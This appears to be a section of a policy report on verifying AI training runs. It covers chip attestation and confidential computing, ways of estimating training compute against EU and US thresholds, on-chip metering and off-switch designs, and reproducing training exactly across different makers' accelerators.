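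Closing the gap would take a training program that records evidence of its work. Ruiloba Portilla calls this idea hardware-backed workload certificates. The chip's security functions would sign a certificate stating that specific code and data had produced a given model, and the verifier would check the certificate instead of the data. Aguirre and Millet's proof of concept and the *PAL\*M* framework are early versions of this approach. Ruiloba Portilla lists serious obstacles, including unsolved technical problems, suppliers the verifier cannot trust, and hardware flaws that nobody can repair after manufacture.

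Such a certificate would also cover only the runs the developer chose to certify. The developer could train another model on the same chips without requesting a certificate. Shavit's plan tries to catch uncertified runs by having the firmware log every chip all the time, and Nvidia's list of claims has no equivalent.

Confidential computing protects the wrong party for AI verification. Nvidia designed it so that a customer could use a machine without trusting the machine's owner, but in verification the party under suspicion is often the customer, the lab training the model.

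The mismatch is clearest in the "bare metal" mode that Nvidia introduced in October 2026, in which a lab controls a whole physical server and manages all its software. According to Nvidia's documentation, the building's owner is not trusted, while "the tenant’s host software and administrators remain trusted". Nvidia presents this mode as the one for AI labs. It would help a lab keep its model from a cloud company, but a regulator investigating the lab would be relying on the lab's own administrators.

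A virtual machine suits a verifier better, because the main processor reports what software it loaded. The verifier would still have to examine that software in advance and make sure the lab could not change it during the run.

Protected mode also restricts tools that could help measure a run. Asad and Grunseid found that Nvidia's profiling software, which records what a GPU is working on, turns off its GPU tracing when protection is on. Nvidia does this deliberately, because detailed records of a chip's activity could leak its secrets. A regulator therefore could not use these two tools together to get both an attested chip and a detailed log of its work.

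### How the makers compare

One maker's answers can't be assumed to apply to another maker's chips. Another chip may keep its secret key in a different place, or its maker may publish no reference values. The table therefore uses three labels for missing answers. "Not present" means that the documentation shows that the chip lacks the function, and "not published" means that the maker has not made the information public. "Not checked" means that this comparison did not cover the function, which may well exist and be documented.

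| Question | Nvidia Hopper (H100, H200) | Nvidia Blackwell (B200, B300) | Nvidia Rubin | AMD Instinct, Google TPU, Amazon Trainium, Microsoft Maia, Huawei Ascend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the root of trust? | On the GPU, with a second one on the host | On the GPU, with a second one on the host | In hardware; exact location not checked | Not checked |
| Can an outsider get a report? | Yes, if the user of the machine cooperates | Yes, if the user of the machine cooperates | Attestation supported; procedure not checked | Not checked |
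| Who issues the GPU's certificates? | Nvidia | Nvidia | Not checked | Not checked |
| Does protection cover linked chips? | Eight GPUs and four switches; NVLink encryption not present | Eight GPUs with encrypted links; 72-GPU rack supported, extent of a single domain unclear | 72 GPUs and 36 main processors in one domain | Not checked |
| What has the maker documented? | List of claims and reference values; most firmware code not published | Overview and verification process; most firmware code not published | Product overview; technical details not checked | Not checked |
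| What could a verifier check today? | Identity, firmware and settings of one GPU or a server of eight | The same, with encrypted links between the eight GPUs | The same for a whole rack, according to Nvidia | Not checked |

Nvidia's documentation has gaps, and some of what exists is out of date. The current list of claims still describes one check as confirming that a chip belongs to the Ampere or Hopper generation, although Nvidia also attests Blackwell chips.

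Outside evidence about the other makers is thin and a little old. In September 2025, *Confidential LLM Inference* described Nvidia's system as the only trusted execution environment for accelerators entering the market on a large scale. That claim concerns full protection for data and models. An accelerator without such an environment could still have a built-in key, check its firmware and sign reports, which might be all a verifier needs. There is also no basic technical barrier to protecting other designs. Gu and colleagues cite research on confidential computing for two other types of AI accelerator, and note that researchers can usually change that hardware more freely than a commercial GPU.

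A verifier would first need to find out whether the accelerator in each of the other designs signs its own report. A report from the server's main processor shows what that processor loaded, but without a signature from the accelerator it cannot show which accelerator did the work. AMD's SEV-SNP, for example, is a feature of its main processors, so a report from it is not evidence about an AMD Instinct accelerator.

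A verifier also needs to know who holds the keys used to sign a chip's certificates. When a lab rents Nvidia chips from a cloud company, one firm makes the chip, another runs the machine and a third trains the model. Google can do all three when it trains its own models on TPUs. If Google also issued the TPU's certificates, a regulator checking one of its training runs would rely on Google to confirm that the chip and its firmware were genuine. Huawei's chips would raise a similar problem for a foreign government, as Nvidia's already do for China.

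## Can computing be counted in the same way on different chips?

Attestation reports don't include how much computing a chip has done, so a verifier has to get that figure another way. Developers usually estimate it, either from the size of the model and its training data or from the number of chips and how long they ran. The first method gives the same result whichever chips are used, while the second depends on the chip, the number format and how busy the chips were, but is easier for an outsider to check.

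### Two ways to estimate training compute

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, explain the usual formula. In the forward pass, the model makes a prediction, which takes about two operations for each parameter, or weight. In the backward pass, the training program works out how to adjust the parameters, which takes about four more. So:

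training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula counts only the active ones.

The formula leaves out some of the work that grows with the length of the text, but the error is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10²⁵ from the simple formula and 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed calculation, a difference of about 6 per cent.

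The hardware estimate uses different information:

training compute = chips × time in seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that it achieves in practice. It is always well below 100 per cent because parts of the chip wait for data or for earlier calculations to finish.

The H100 can perform at most 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40 per cent utilisation, the 100-billion-parameter model would take about 6.3 million chip-hours to train, or 30 days on roughly 8,800 chips.

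Suppose a cloud company reports the 6.3 million chip-hours to a verifier who doesn't know the utilisation. Assuming 30 to 50 per cent, the verifier would estimate between 6.8 × 10²⁴ and 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That range includes the EU's 10²⁵ threshold, so the verifier could not tell whether the model had crossed it. Erben and colleagues put typical utilisation for language models at 20 to 60 per cent, which would widen the range to between 4.5 × 10²⁴ and 1.35 × 10²⁵.

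Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators ask for both estimates and compare them, and suggest treating a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. The two methods usually agree, and differ by at most a factor of two even when researchers have to guess some inputs. A tenfold threshold would catch gross errors, but a developer who understated one figure by half would still be within the normal range of disagreement. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison would also miss a developer who falsified both figures consistently.

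Heim and Koessler acknowledge in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that there is no standard way to measure training compute. They think the exact method isn't critical, because the compute used for the largest training runs grows about fourfold each year, so an error of a factor of two is equivalent to six months of growth. This is a good argument when the threshold is only a first filter for finding the largest models, which is how they want regulators to use it. It is weaker for a treaty that sets a hard limit, because a state could plan its training runs to finish just below it.

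### Shorter numbers and faster chips

Chips can typically do twice as many operations per second on numbers half as long, but shorter numbers are less precise. Developers have mostly trained with 16-bit numbers, and some have moved to 8-bit ones. Nvidia's Blackwell chips also have a 4-bit format.

Published chip speeds can mislead a verifier. Nvidia's datasheet gives the H100 a speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second in 16 bits and 3,958 trillion in 8 bits. According to a footnote, these figures are "with sparsity" and the normal speeds are half as high. With sparsity, developers set half of a model's parameters to zero in a fixed pattern so that the chip can skip them. The higher speeds include multiplications that the chip never performs. A verifier who used them for ordinary training would get an estimate twice as high as it should be.

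How much faster one chip is than another also depends on the number format. Nvidia compares one of the many processing units in the H100 with one in its predecessor, the A100. The H100's unit is twice as fast when both use the same format, and four times as fast when the H100 uses 8-bit numbers and the A100 uses 16-bit numbers.

The table below shows the effect on the verifier's estimate. Each row assumes 6.3 million chip-hours and 30 to 50 per cent utilisation. The A100's speed comes from Heim and Koessler, and Trainium2's is the rating Epoch AI uses.

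| Chip and format | Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Compared with 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100, 16-bit | 312 | 2.1 × 10²⁴ to 3.5 × 10²⁴ | Below |
| Nvidia H100, 16-bit | 989 | 6.8 × 10²⁴ to 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Unclear |
| Amazon Trainium2, 8-bit | 1,299 | 8.9 × 10²⁴ to 1.5 × 10²⁵ | Unclear |
| Nvidia H100, 8-bit | 1,979 | 1.4 × 10²⁵ to 2.3 × 10²⁵ | Above |

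A verifier therefore learns little from a bill for chip-hours without knowing the type of chip and the number format. The type of chip is easy to establish if the chip can attest to its identity. The format is harder to establish, because the developer's software sets it and can change it during a run.

American export rules use a measure called Total Processing Performance (TPP), which adjusts for the length of the numbers a chip processes. TPP is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second and without sparsity, multiplied by that length in bits. The H100's datasheet speeds give a TPP of about 15,832 in both 16 bits (989.5 × 16) and 8 bits (1,979 × 8), because the chip's speed doubles when the length halves. Trainium2's 8-bit speed gives a TPP of 10,392. Companies applying for licences to export AI chips must add up the TPP of every chip in the shipment, according to the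 regulations reproduced on the website CustomsMobile.

TPP rates what a chip could do, so it doesn't show how long or how well anyone used the chip. A regulator could multiply TPP by time and utilisation to get a total that doesn't depend on the format. But that total would be a poor guide to what a model can do. If the developer in the example switched from 16 bits to 8, training would still take 9 × 10²⁴ operations, but the bit-weighted total would halve. Erben and colleagues report that a model trained in 32 bits performs only marginally better than one trained in 16 bits with the same number of operations. If the same is true of 8 bits, a limit on the bit-weighted total would let developers double the size of their training runs by changing format.

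Formulas for comparing computers have gone out of date before. In 2006 the US government replaced an earlier export measure, Composite Theoretical Performance, because it had "been unable to keep up with advances in computer architecture technology". *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (Federal Register, 2006) explains that the old formula gave similar ratings to ordinary computers and to specialised machines that mattered more for national security. The old formula also counted operations on short numbers, as TPP does.

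Even shorter formats could cause further disagreement. Some experimental models use one-bit weights and replace most multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the standard formula could fall to as little as 0.16 for such models. However, they calculated that figure from the energy each operation uses, not by counting operations. A rule that counted each addition as one operation would give a much higher total.

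### What the law tells developers to count

The European Union has the most detailed public rules on counting training compute. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and so may pose a systemic risk. A lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, helps identify which models count as general-purpose, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's compute, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the rules.

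The United States set a higher threshold, 10²⁶ operations, in a 2023 executive order that required developers to report to the government. Ansari notes that a new order revoked that order in January 2025. The 2023 order also set a separate speed threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second for large computing clusters. A speed threshold is easier to check from a chip's specifications, but it applies to a cluster whether or not anyone trains a model on it.

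The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow developers to estimate training compute with the model formula, the hardware formula or another method. Their estimate should, in their best judgement, be accurate to within 30 per cent, and they should document their assumptions. The Commission allows this margin partly because developers may have to make the estimate before training ends. A developer could therefore report 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith for a run that used 1.1 × 10²⁵.

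All operations count equally, whatever the number format. This rule avoids the loophole in a bit-weighted count, but anyone checking a hardware estimate needs to know which format the developer used.

If a run uses several kinds of chip, the Commission tells developers to average the chips' peak speeds, weighted by the number of each kind. This can introduce an error if the chips differ in utilisation. For example, a developer might train on 5,000 H100s at 30 per cent utilisation and 5,000 A100s at 50 per cent. The average peak speed is about 650 trillion operations per second, and the average utilisation is 40 per cent. Multiplying these averages overstates the total by about 15 per cent, because the faster chips had the lower utilisation. The error is within the permitted margin, and the developer could avoid it by calculating each group separately.

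The Commission also says that, as a general rule, developers should count all computing that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes generating synthetic data (training text written by a model), unless the data is publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the computing for all 100 counts.

When developers count training compute for legal purposes, they can leave out evaluations, failed experiments and research that only taught their staff something. They can also leave out the training of helper models, such as a reward model that scores the main model's answers, and the recalculation of intermediate results that the chip discarded to save memory. Even a perfect meter inside the chip would record this work too, so its reading could be too high for legal purposes.

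These details have mattered more since August 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the European Commission had gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million.

### Counting inside the chip

Chips already contain counters that could help. Ansari, citing an analysis by the research organisation RAND, lists H100 performance counters for floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, power use and data moving over the chip's connections. Engineers use them to find out why a program is slow.

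Ansari considers adapting these counters the cheapest route to on-chip metering, and suggests it for domestic rules where the cloud company cooperates. It is also the weakest of the designs against a dishonest owner, because the counters were built for debugging and the owner can access them through the firmware. Nvidia's profiling tools stop tracing the GPU in protected mode, so a verifier would also need Nvidia to provide a trusted way to read the counters.

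Each chip maker decides which counters to include and what they record. One counter might count a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, while another might count a single instruction that performs thousands of operations. A verifier could convert between the two readings, but only with accurate documentation from each maker. The verifier would also need to test the conversion, since a maker that trains its own models could benefit from a counter that undercounts.

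A simpler unit is the clock cycle, the regular tick that sets the pace of a chip's work. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposes it for a licensing system that runs in firmware. The government would license each chip for a set number of cycles, and the chip would stop when it had used them. The paper proposes this unit partly because every AI chip can track its clock cycles. Chips also tend to have several clocks, which the firmware could compare to detect tampering.

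Clock cycles measure time more than work. Each processing unit in an H100 can do about twice as much 16-bit arithmetic per cycle as one in an A100, and the H100 has more of them. Cycles also pass while a chip waits for data. To convert cycles to FLOP, a regulator would need a conversion rate for every chip and an estimate of utilisation, which the bill for chip-hours also lacked. The design doesn't need a FLOP figure, because its purpose is to switch chips on or off.

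Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes putting the control into the chip's circuits instead. The design spreads thousands of small "security blocks" across the accelerator. Each block controls a simple but essential task, such as adding numbers or routing data, and works as follows:

1. When the chip starts, the block's usage allowance is zero, so it blocks its task.
2. The block generates a random number and sends it, usually through the chip's owner, to whoever authorises use of the chip.
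3. The authoriser signs a licence for that number and returns it.
4. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops its task until it receives another licence.

A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need at most 400 million, or about 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100. The number of blocks protects the design, because an attacker who wanted to use a chip without permission would have to disable most of them without damaging the circuits they control. The blocks hold only a public key, so the attacker cannot gain anything by extracting it.

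Many chipmakers could use the design, because it needs only standard circuit components and chipmakers routinely add ready-made blocks from outside suppliers. But each chipmaker would have to decide which tasks the blocks control, and someone would have to audit each chip's layout to check that no calculation could bypass them.

Ansari classes the design as on-chip metering, although Petrie presents it as an off-switch. It keeps a count, but not necessarily in FLOP. Allowances of a billion additions on one chip and a billion routing decisions on another could correspond to very different amounts of training. To enforce a shared limit, regulators would have to measure how quickly typical training runs used up the allowance on each type of chip. Alternatively, a separate processor beside the accelerator could do the counting.

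### When training includes generating text

Even an exact count from every chip would not determine how much computing went into a model, because developers increasingly mix training with generating text. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many answers to a problem, a program or another model scores them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Generating the answers requires only forward passes, which take about two operations per parameter per token. The standard formula omits this work because it counts only the tokens used in training.

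Whether developers count the computing used to generate training data can determine whether a model crosses a legal threshold. Suppose a 100-billion-parameter model has used 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in training and then generates 5 trillion tokens of answers, and the developer trains it further on the best tenth. Generating the answers takes 10²⁴ FLOP and the extra training takes 3 × 10²³. The total is 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP if generating the answers counts, which is above the EU threshold of 10²⁵, and 9.3 × 10²⁴ if it doesn't. The Commission's rule on discarded synthetic data suggests that it should count.

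Researchers disagree about what to include. Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 for counting only the first large training run, because later stages usually added around 1 per cent and at most about 14 per cent, which is roughly what the extra stage in the example adds. In 2025, Erben and colleagues reported that DeepSeek had used about 20 per cent of the compute for its R1 model on later stages, and they recommended counting all work that directly changes the model's weights. They would leave out synthetic data that a developer could reuse for other models, which the Commission includes, but would count output that is useful only for the model being trained. That output probably includes many of the answers produced during reinforcement learning.

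The developer may also generate the answers on different chips from those that update the weights. For example, it could train in 16 bits on H100s and generate text in 8 bits on TPUs that are better suited to inference. The verifier would then need a separate peak speed, number format and utilisation for each group of chips. Generating text often uses a smaller share of a chip's peak speed than training does, because the chip spends more time fetching weights from memory. A verifier who assumed the same 40 per cent utilisation for both groups would probably overestimate the total computation.

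Generating text for training uses the same forward passes as answering customers, so the chip's counter would record both in the same way. When training and generation share one chip, standard utilisation figures can't separate them. Erben and colleagues suggest using the peak speed of the shorter number format for everything, which errs on the high side. If an H100 spent half its time on 16-bit training, the computing in that half would be counted double.

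Developers could keep the tasks on separate chips, but Erben and colleagues warn that this might slow communication between the chips. Separating the tasks would not help with text from another company's model, because the developer has no access to that company's chips. UltraFeedback, a public training dataset, contains output from 17 models, and the companies behind many of them have not disclosed how much computing they used. To assign such work to the right model, a verifier would have to trace the data as well as count the operations.

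## Can a training run done on one kind of chip be checked on another?

Recomputation, in which a verifier repeats part of the training and compares the results, can show what data a developer used and which model resulted, while a count of operations can't. Researchers have reproduced small amounts of training exactly across different makers' hardware, but only with software written for the purpose. With ordinary software, the same training gives different results on different chips, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the developer's record is false.

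### How a verifier repeats part of a run

Shavit's training transcript includes checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that the developer saves every *k* training steps. It also includes the random seed, a number that determines all the random choices.

Shavit's check adapts an earlier method called proof of learning:

1. The verifier picks several pairs of neighbouring checkpoints.
2. It loads the earlier checkpoint of each pair and trains for *k* steps on the recorded data.
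3. It compares the resulting weights, *W*′, with the developer's later checkpoint, *W*.
4. The stretch passes if ‖*W* − *W*′‖ < ε.

The double bars stand for the distance between the two sets of weights, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The tolerance, ε, allows for differences that arise even when the training was done honestly.

Each stretch starts from a recorded checkpoint, so differences can build up for only *k* steps. A smaller *k* allows a smaller tolerance, but the developer then has to store more checkpoints, and Shavit notes that each may take up terabytes.

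Shavit also suggests that developers commit to their settings and data before training starts by having the chip log a hash of them. This is hard for reinforcement learning, because the model generates part of its own training data during the run.

If the verifier can reproduce the weights exactly, it doesn't need to allow for small numerical differences, and it can compare short hashes instead of full checkpoints. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes such a scheme and estimates that it is one to four years away. But a one-bit difference in any weight changes the hash, so an honest developer would fail the check unless the verifier's arithmetic was identical to the developer's.

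### Why honest runs differ

Chips store numbers with a limited number of digits and round whatever doesn't fit, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. The 32-bit format has 24 significant binary digits, so just above 16,777,216 it can hold only even whole numbers. A chip that calculates (16,777,216 + 1) + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216 after each addition, while one that calculates 16,777,216 + (1 + 1) gets 16,777,218.

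Training involves an enormous number of long sums. An accelerator splits each sum among many small processing units and then combines the partial results. Chips with different numbers of units split the sums differently, and so do clusters with different numbers of chips.

Another cause is that the circuits that multiply matrices don't follow IEEE 754, the standard that sets the rounding rules for ordinary computer arithmetic. According to *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025), following the standard would require relatively expensive extra circuitry, and AI tolerates rounding errors well.

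No public document specifies the rules chipmakers use instead. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MMA-Sim*, worked them out by feeding specially chosen numbers to the chips, then tested each matrix instruction on more than a million sets of random inputs. They needed nine procedures to describe ten generations of GPU, eight from Nvidia and two from AMD.

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists several smaller causes of mismatched results. Chips differ in whether they treat the tiniest numbers as zero, and in whether they round once or twice when they multiply and then add. Different chips also produce different random numbers from the same seed.

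### The same chip, a newer chip and a rival's chip

A training run can be repeated exactly on the same type of chip with the same software. Developers can now prevent, with little slowdown, the drift that Shavit assumed in 2023 would occur even on identical hardware. Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertiSum*, cite a slowdown of 2 per cent for the repeatable mode of Megatron Core, Nvidia's training library. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek made its entire training system for DeepSeek-V4 repeatable.

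The verifier also has to arrange the chips as in the original run. Rhyner and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on AMD GPUs and changed the number or arrangement of the GPUs every 40 steps. An ordinary 4-bit version of the training diverged from the original immediately after the first change. Its loss, a measure of prediction error, eventually differed by as much as 4.2 per cent. A verifier with the right chips, but fewer of them, would have the same problem.

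The way inputs are grouped and split across GPUs also affects the text a model generates, which matters when that text becomes training data. Rhyner and colleagues asked a model 32 questions, first one at a time on a single GPU and then in groups of four on four GPUs. With ordinary 16-bit software in its repeatable mode, only 25 of the 32 answers stayed the same.

Circuits differ between generations of chips from the same maker. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) cites experiments showing that Nvidia's V100, A100 and H100 keep 24, 25 and 26 bits respectively when adding. The gap can be much wider for 8-bit numbers. Xie and colleagues found that the H100 keeps 13 binary digits after the point when it adds their products, while the newer B200 keeps 25. So the H100 drops the smaller number when it adds 1 and 1/16,384 in this mode, but the B200 keeps it.

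In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained models on three types of Nvidia GPU, using the same software version, seed and settings that make runs repeatable. Each type reproduced its own results exactly, but the three types produced models with different weights.

Even a short calculation can give visibly different answers on chips from different makers. Xie and colleagues computed 2048 × 2048 − 2048 × 2048 − 0.000001 on several chips. The correct answer is −0.000001. AMD's MI300X gave −0.25, because it rounds down at a point where most other chips round towards zero or to the nearest value. Other chips' instructions gave 0.

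Rhyner and colleagues also trained the same model on AMD's MI350X and Nvidia's GB200, using ordinary software for each. Both runs started from the same weights and used the same data in the same order, but their losses differed from the first step onward. Over 200 steps, the median difference was 0.75 per cent on web text and 1.19 per cent on computer code, and the largest were 13 and 20 per cent respectively.

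The runs used 4-bit numbers, so these figures probably overstate the problem for longer number formats. In another test in the paper, moving a model from two GPUs to four changed 18 times as many of its predictions in 4-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit.

### Accepting small differences

The simplest answer is to accept results that differ within a set tolerance, as in Shavit's check. The developer can then use any chip and software, and the main burden is storing the checkpoints. However, a tolerance weakens the check. The verifier could set it to zero for identical chips in the same arrangement, but for chips from different makers it would have to cover differences like those in the AMD and Nvidia runs. No one has published an agreed value for this.

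### Recording the rounding

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh published the first of the exact methods described here. The trainer and the auditor both calculate in 64-bit numbers and round to 32 bits after each layer of the model. Differences between chips usually affect only the last few digits, so rounding removes them. Occasionally, though, two chips get results on either side of a rounding boundary, just as 2.4999 rounds to 2 but 2.5001 rounds to 3. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded, and the auditor copies that choice in borderline cases.

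The researchers trained an image model with 23 million parameters and fine-tuned the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 on Shakespeare. For every pairing of the three GPU types, the trainer and the auditor ended with identical weights. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

Storage would be a bigger obstacle for a large model. The auditor needed about 25 corrections or fewer per step, but the trainer couldn't predict which ones, so it had to log every value. For GPT-2, the compressed log was about 20 megabytes per step of 512 tokens, or roughly 40 kilobytes per token. At that rate, a run on 15 trillion tokens would produce about 600,000 terabytes of logs, even for a model as small as GPT-2. Srivastava and colleagues also left training across several chips to future work.

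### Fixing the order of operations

The log is unnecessary if every chip adds the same numbers in the same order. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) presents a software library called RepOps that enforces this order. Each entry in a matrix product is a separate sum, so RepOps lets the chip calculate many entries at once but adds the terms within each entry in a fixed sequence.

The fixed sequence slows the chip down. Training a Llama model of about 1 billion parameters took 67 per cent longer on an A100 and 374 per cent longer on the less powerful T4. Arun and colleagues measured these slowdowns only on single Nvidia GPUs, in 32-bit arithmetic. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* cites a fixed-order method for running finished models that reduces matrix-multiplication speed by only about 20 per cent.

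Partial fixes don't always make results match exactly across chips. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) tested an earlier method that does every calculation in 32 bits. The A100, L40S and H100 still computed slightly different values, although the models usually chose the same words. The paper's own fixed-order method produced identical results across three Nvidia generations for the linear layers, which are a major part of the model.

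Fixing the order of operations works only if the chips also round the same way. Arun and colleagues chose 32-bit arithmetic because chips widely follow the IEEE standard for it. Most large training runs instead use faster matrix circuits and shorter number formats, and chipmakers follow different rules for these.

OPEN-1B is the largest demonstration of the fixed-order approach. Gensyn, the company behind RepOps, trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens, using 48 H100s for about a month. Most of the matrix multiplications used 8-bit whole numbers, which chips can add without rounding. Gensyn published the data, the code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for every step.

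Anyone can repeat a step on an Nvidia GPU, an Apple chip or an ordinary x86 or ARM processor and check that the result matches exactly. The software computes the share of each of the 48 GPUs in turn, so one machine can reproduce the whole cluster's work. To support all these chips, the software has to work within the limits of the least capable. For example, Apple's GPUs treat the tiniest numbers as zero, so RepOps makes every other chip do the same.

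Donaghy and colleagues report that training with their software was 5.2 to 6.8 times slower than ordinary 16-bit training. A developer would have to accept that slowdown for the entire run, because the verifier chooses which steps to check only after the run is over.

Repeating the entire run on a single H100 would take more than two years at the speed the cluster achieved per GPU. Donaghy and colleagues therefore propose that many volunteers each check a few steps. Their release lets outsiders audit the run, but it isn't a completed audit.

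Arun and colleagues propose a way to settle disputes with less computation when two parties run the same training and get different results. The parties compare hashes to find the first step at which they disagree, and then the first operation within that step. A referee repeats only that operation. The method identifies the wrong result if at least one party is honest, but it requires running the training twice.

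### Adding without rounding

Rhyner and colleagues make the order of addition irrelevant by avoiding rounding. The numbers in 4-bit training have so few digits that a chip can usually add their products in 32-bit arithmetic without rounding. An exact sum is the same in any order and under any maker's rounding rules. Their software, CertiSum, checks whether rounding could have affected each result and, if so, recalculates that result exactly. On web text, 99.2 per cent of matrix multiplication results needed no more than the 24 bits of precision that 32-bit arithmetic provides.

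The researchers repeated the comparison between AMD's MI350X and Nvidia's GB200 with this software. All 200 steps matched exactly, including the final weights, whether the runs used one GPU or four. This is the strongest published evidence that accelerators from two different makers can produce the same training run.

The slowdown is moderate. On AMD's chips, where the researchers measured it, each step took about 12 to 60 per cent longer than in ordinary 4-bit training for larger inputs, and up to 77 per cent longer for smaller ones. For the larger inputs, this was still at least as fast as ordinary 16-bit training.

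However, the method depends on which number format the developer chooses. Rhyner and colleagues expect 8-bit numbers to need exact recalculation more often, which would slow the chip further. The chip also needs circuits for 4-bit arithmetic to reach full speed, which the H100 lacks.

### Imitating the other chip

The verifier can also imitate the developer's chip without changing the developer's software. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) reproduced matrix multiplications from three generations of Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor. Every result matched exactly, including those for 4,096 by 4,096 matrices. *MMA-Sim*, a software model, does the same for ten chip generations, including AMD's MI250X and MI300X.

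This approach adds almost no overhead for the developer. The verifier has to know which GPU did the work, which an attestation report could establish. The verifier also has to run the imitation on an ordinary processor, which is far slower than an accelerator.

Badash and colleagues reproduced matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the computing in training. To repeat a complete training step, a verifier would also have to match the other calculations and the order in which the developer's chips combined their results. Someone would have to study each new chip unless its maker published the rules for its arithmetic.

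### Keeping a neutral cluster of each design

If the verifier has the same kind of chip as the developer, it doesn't need to account for differences between chip designs. Shavit's plan already includes a sealed cluster that both sides trust, so the verifier could keep one such cluster for each kind of chip.

Shavit expects the cost of checking to grow in proportion to developers' computing. To repeat 1 per cent of a run that used 8,800 chips, in the same time as the original run, a verifier would need about 88 chips of the same kind. It would also need software that gives the same result on 88 chips as on 8,800, or have to tolerate some difference between the results.

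Each additional chip design requires another cluster, with its own networking, software and security checks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) lists small clusters that both sides can physically secure among the open challenges. A verifier could use fewer clusters by covering only the designs that developers use for their largest runs, but it would still depend on each chip's maker to supply the hardware.

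### How large the checked runs are

No one appears to have published a check of a large training run using a different manufacturer's chips. The table compares the sizes of three experiments, using the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

| Experiment | Hardware that can give matching results | Training | Approximate compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | Three types of Nvidia GPU | GPT-2, adapted on 1.1 million tokens | 8 × 10¹⁴ |
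| Rhyner and colleagues | AMD MI350X and Nvidia GB200 | 8 billion parameters, about 820,000 tokens | 4 × 10¹⁶ |
| Donaghy and colleagues | Nvidia GPUs, Apple chips, x86 and ARM processors, one step at a time | 1.6 billion parameters, 400 billion tokens | 4 × 10²¹ |

The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is about 2,600 times the compute of the OPEN-1B run and about 250 million times that of the run that matched on AMD and Nvidia accelerators.

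None of these experiments included Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium or Huawei's Ascend. Someone would have to adapt the reproducible software to these chips, or work out their rounding rules, before a verifier could check their runs exactly on another maker's chip. Until then, the verifier would need a cluster of the same design or a tolerance wide enough to cover differences that no one has measured publicly.

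## Can shared standards or added hardware make the chip design matter less?

Shared standards and added hardware can reduce how much a verifier needs to know about each accelerator, but no published design removes that need. Shared report formats still rely on each maker's keys and firmware. A separate processor beside the accelerator could do much of the checking, though someone would have to adapt it to each accelerator design. Network and power measurements need the least help from chip makers, and researchers have begun to test power measurements on Nvidia chips.

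### Common components and report formats

Several standards already cover parts of attestation. DICE, from the Trusted Computing Group, sets out how a chip can derive a key from a secret built in at the factory and a hash of the first firmware it loads. If someone changes that firmware, the chip derives a different key, which doesn't match the certificate for the original version.

SPDM, from the industry group DMTF, defines the messages that one component uses to request another's certificates and measurements. Nvidia's H100 uses it. The IETF's attestation architecture, published in 2023, defines roles such as the device that produces the evidence, the verifier that checks it and the supplier of the reference values. It doesn't prescribe a particular chip or report format. The IETF is also separately developing CoRIM, a common format for reference values. Nvidia uses CoRIM for some of its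 network cards and switches.

Caliptra and OpenTitan are open designs for the root of trust, so anyone can inspect them. lowRISC, a British non-profit, manages OpenTitan. Caliptra is a block of circuits that a designer can build into a larger chip, such as an accelerator. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which all design accelerators, launched it in 2022. Amazon and Huawei were not among the founders. The founders' support doesn't show which of their accelerators contain the block, so a verifier would have to check each product.

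A verifier could use one program to read reports from several makers if they shared a format, but two reports in the same format can deserve very different levels of trust. Suppose two accelerators each report that their firmware matches an approved version. One maker has published the firmware's code and let outsiders test how well the chip protects its key, while the other has published only a hash. Both signatures are valid, but the verifier knows what the first chip's firmware does and has to trust the second maker's account of its own.

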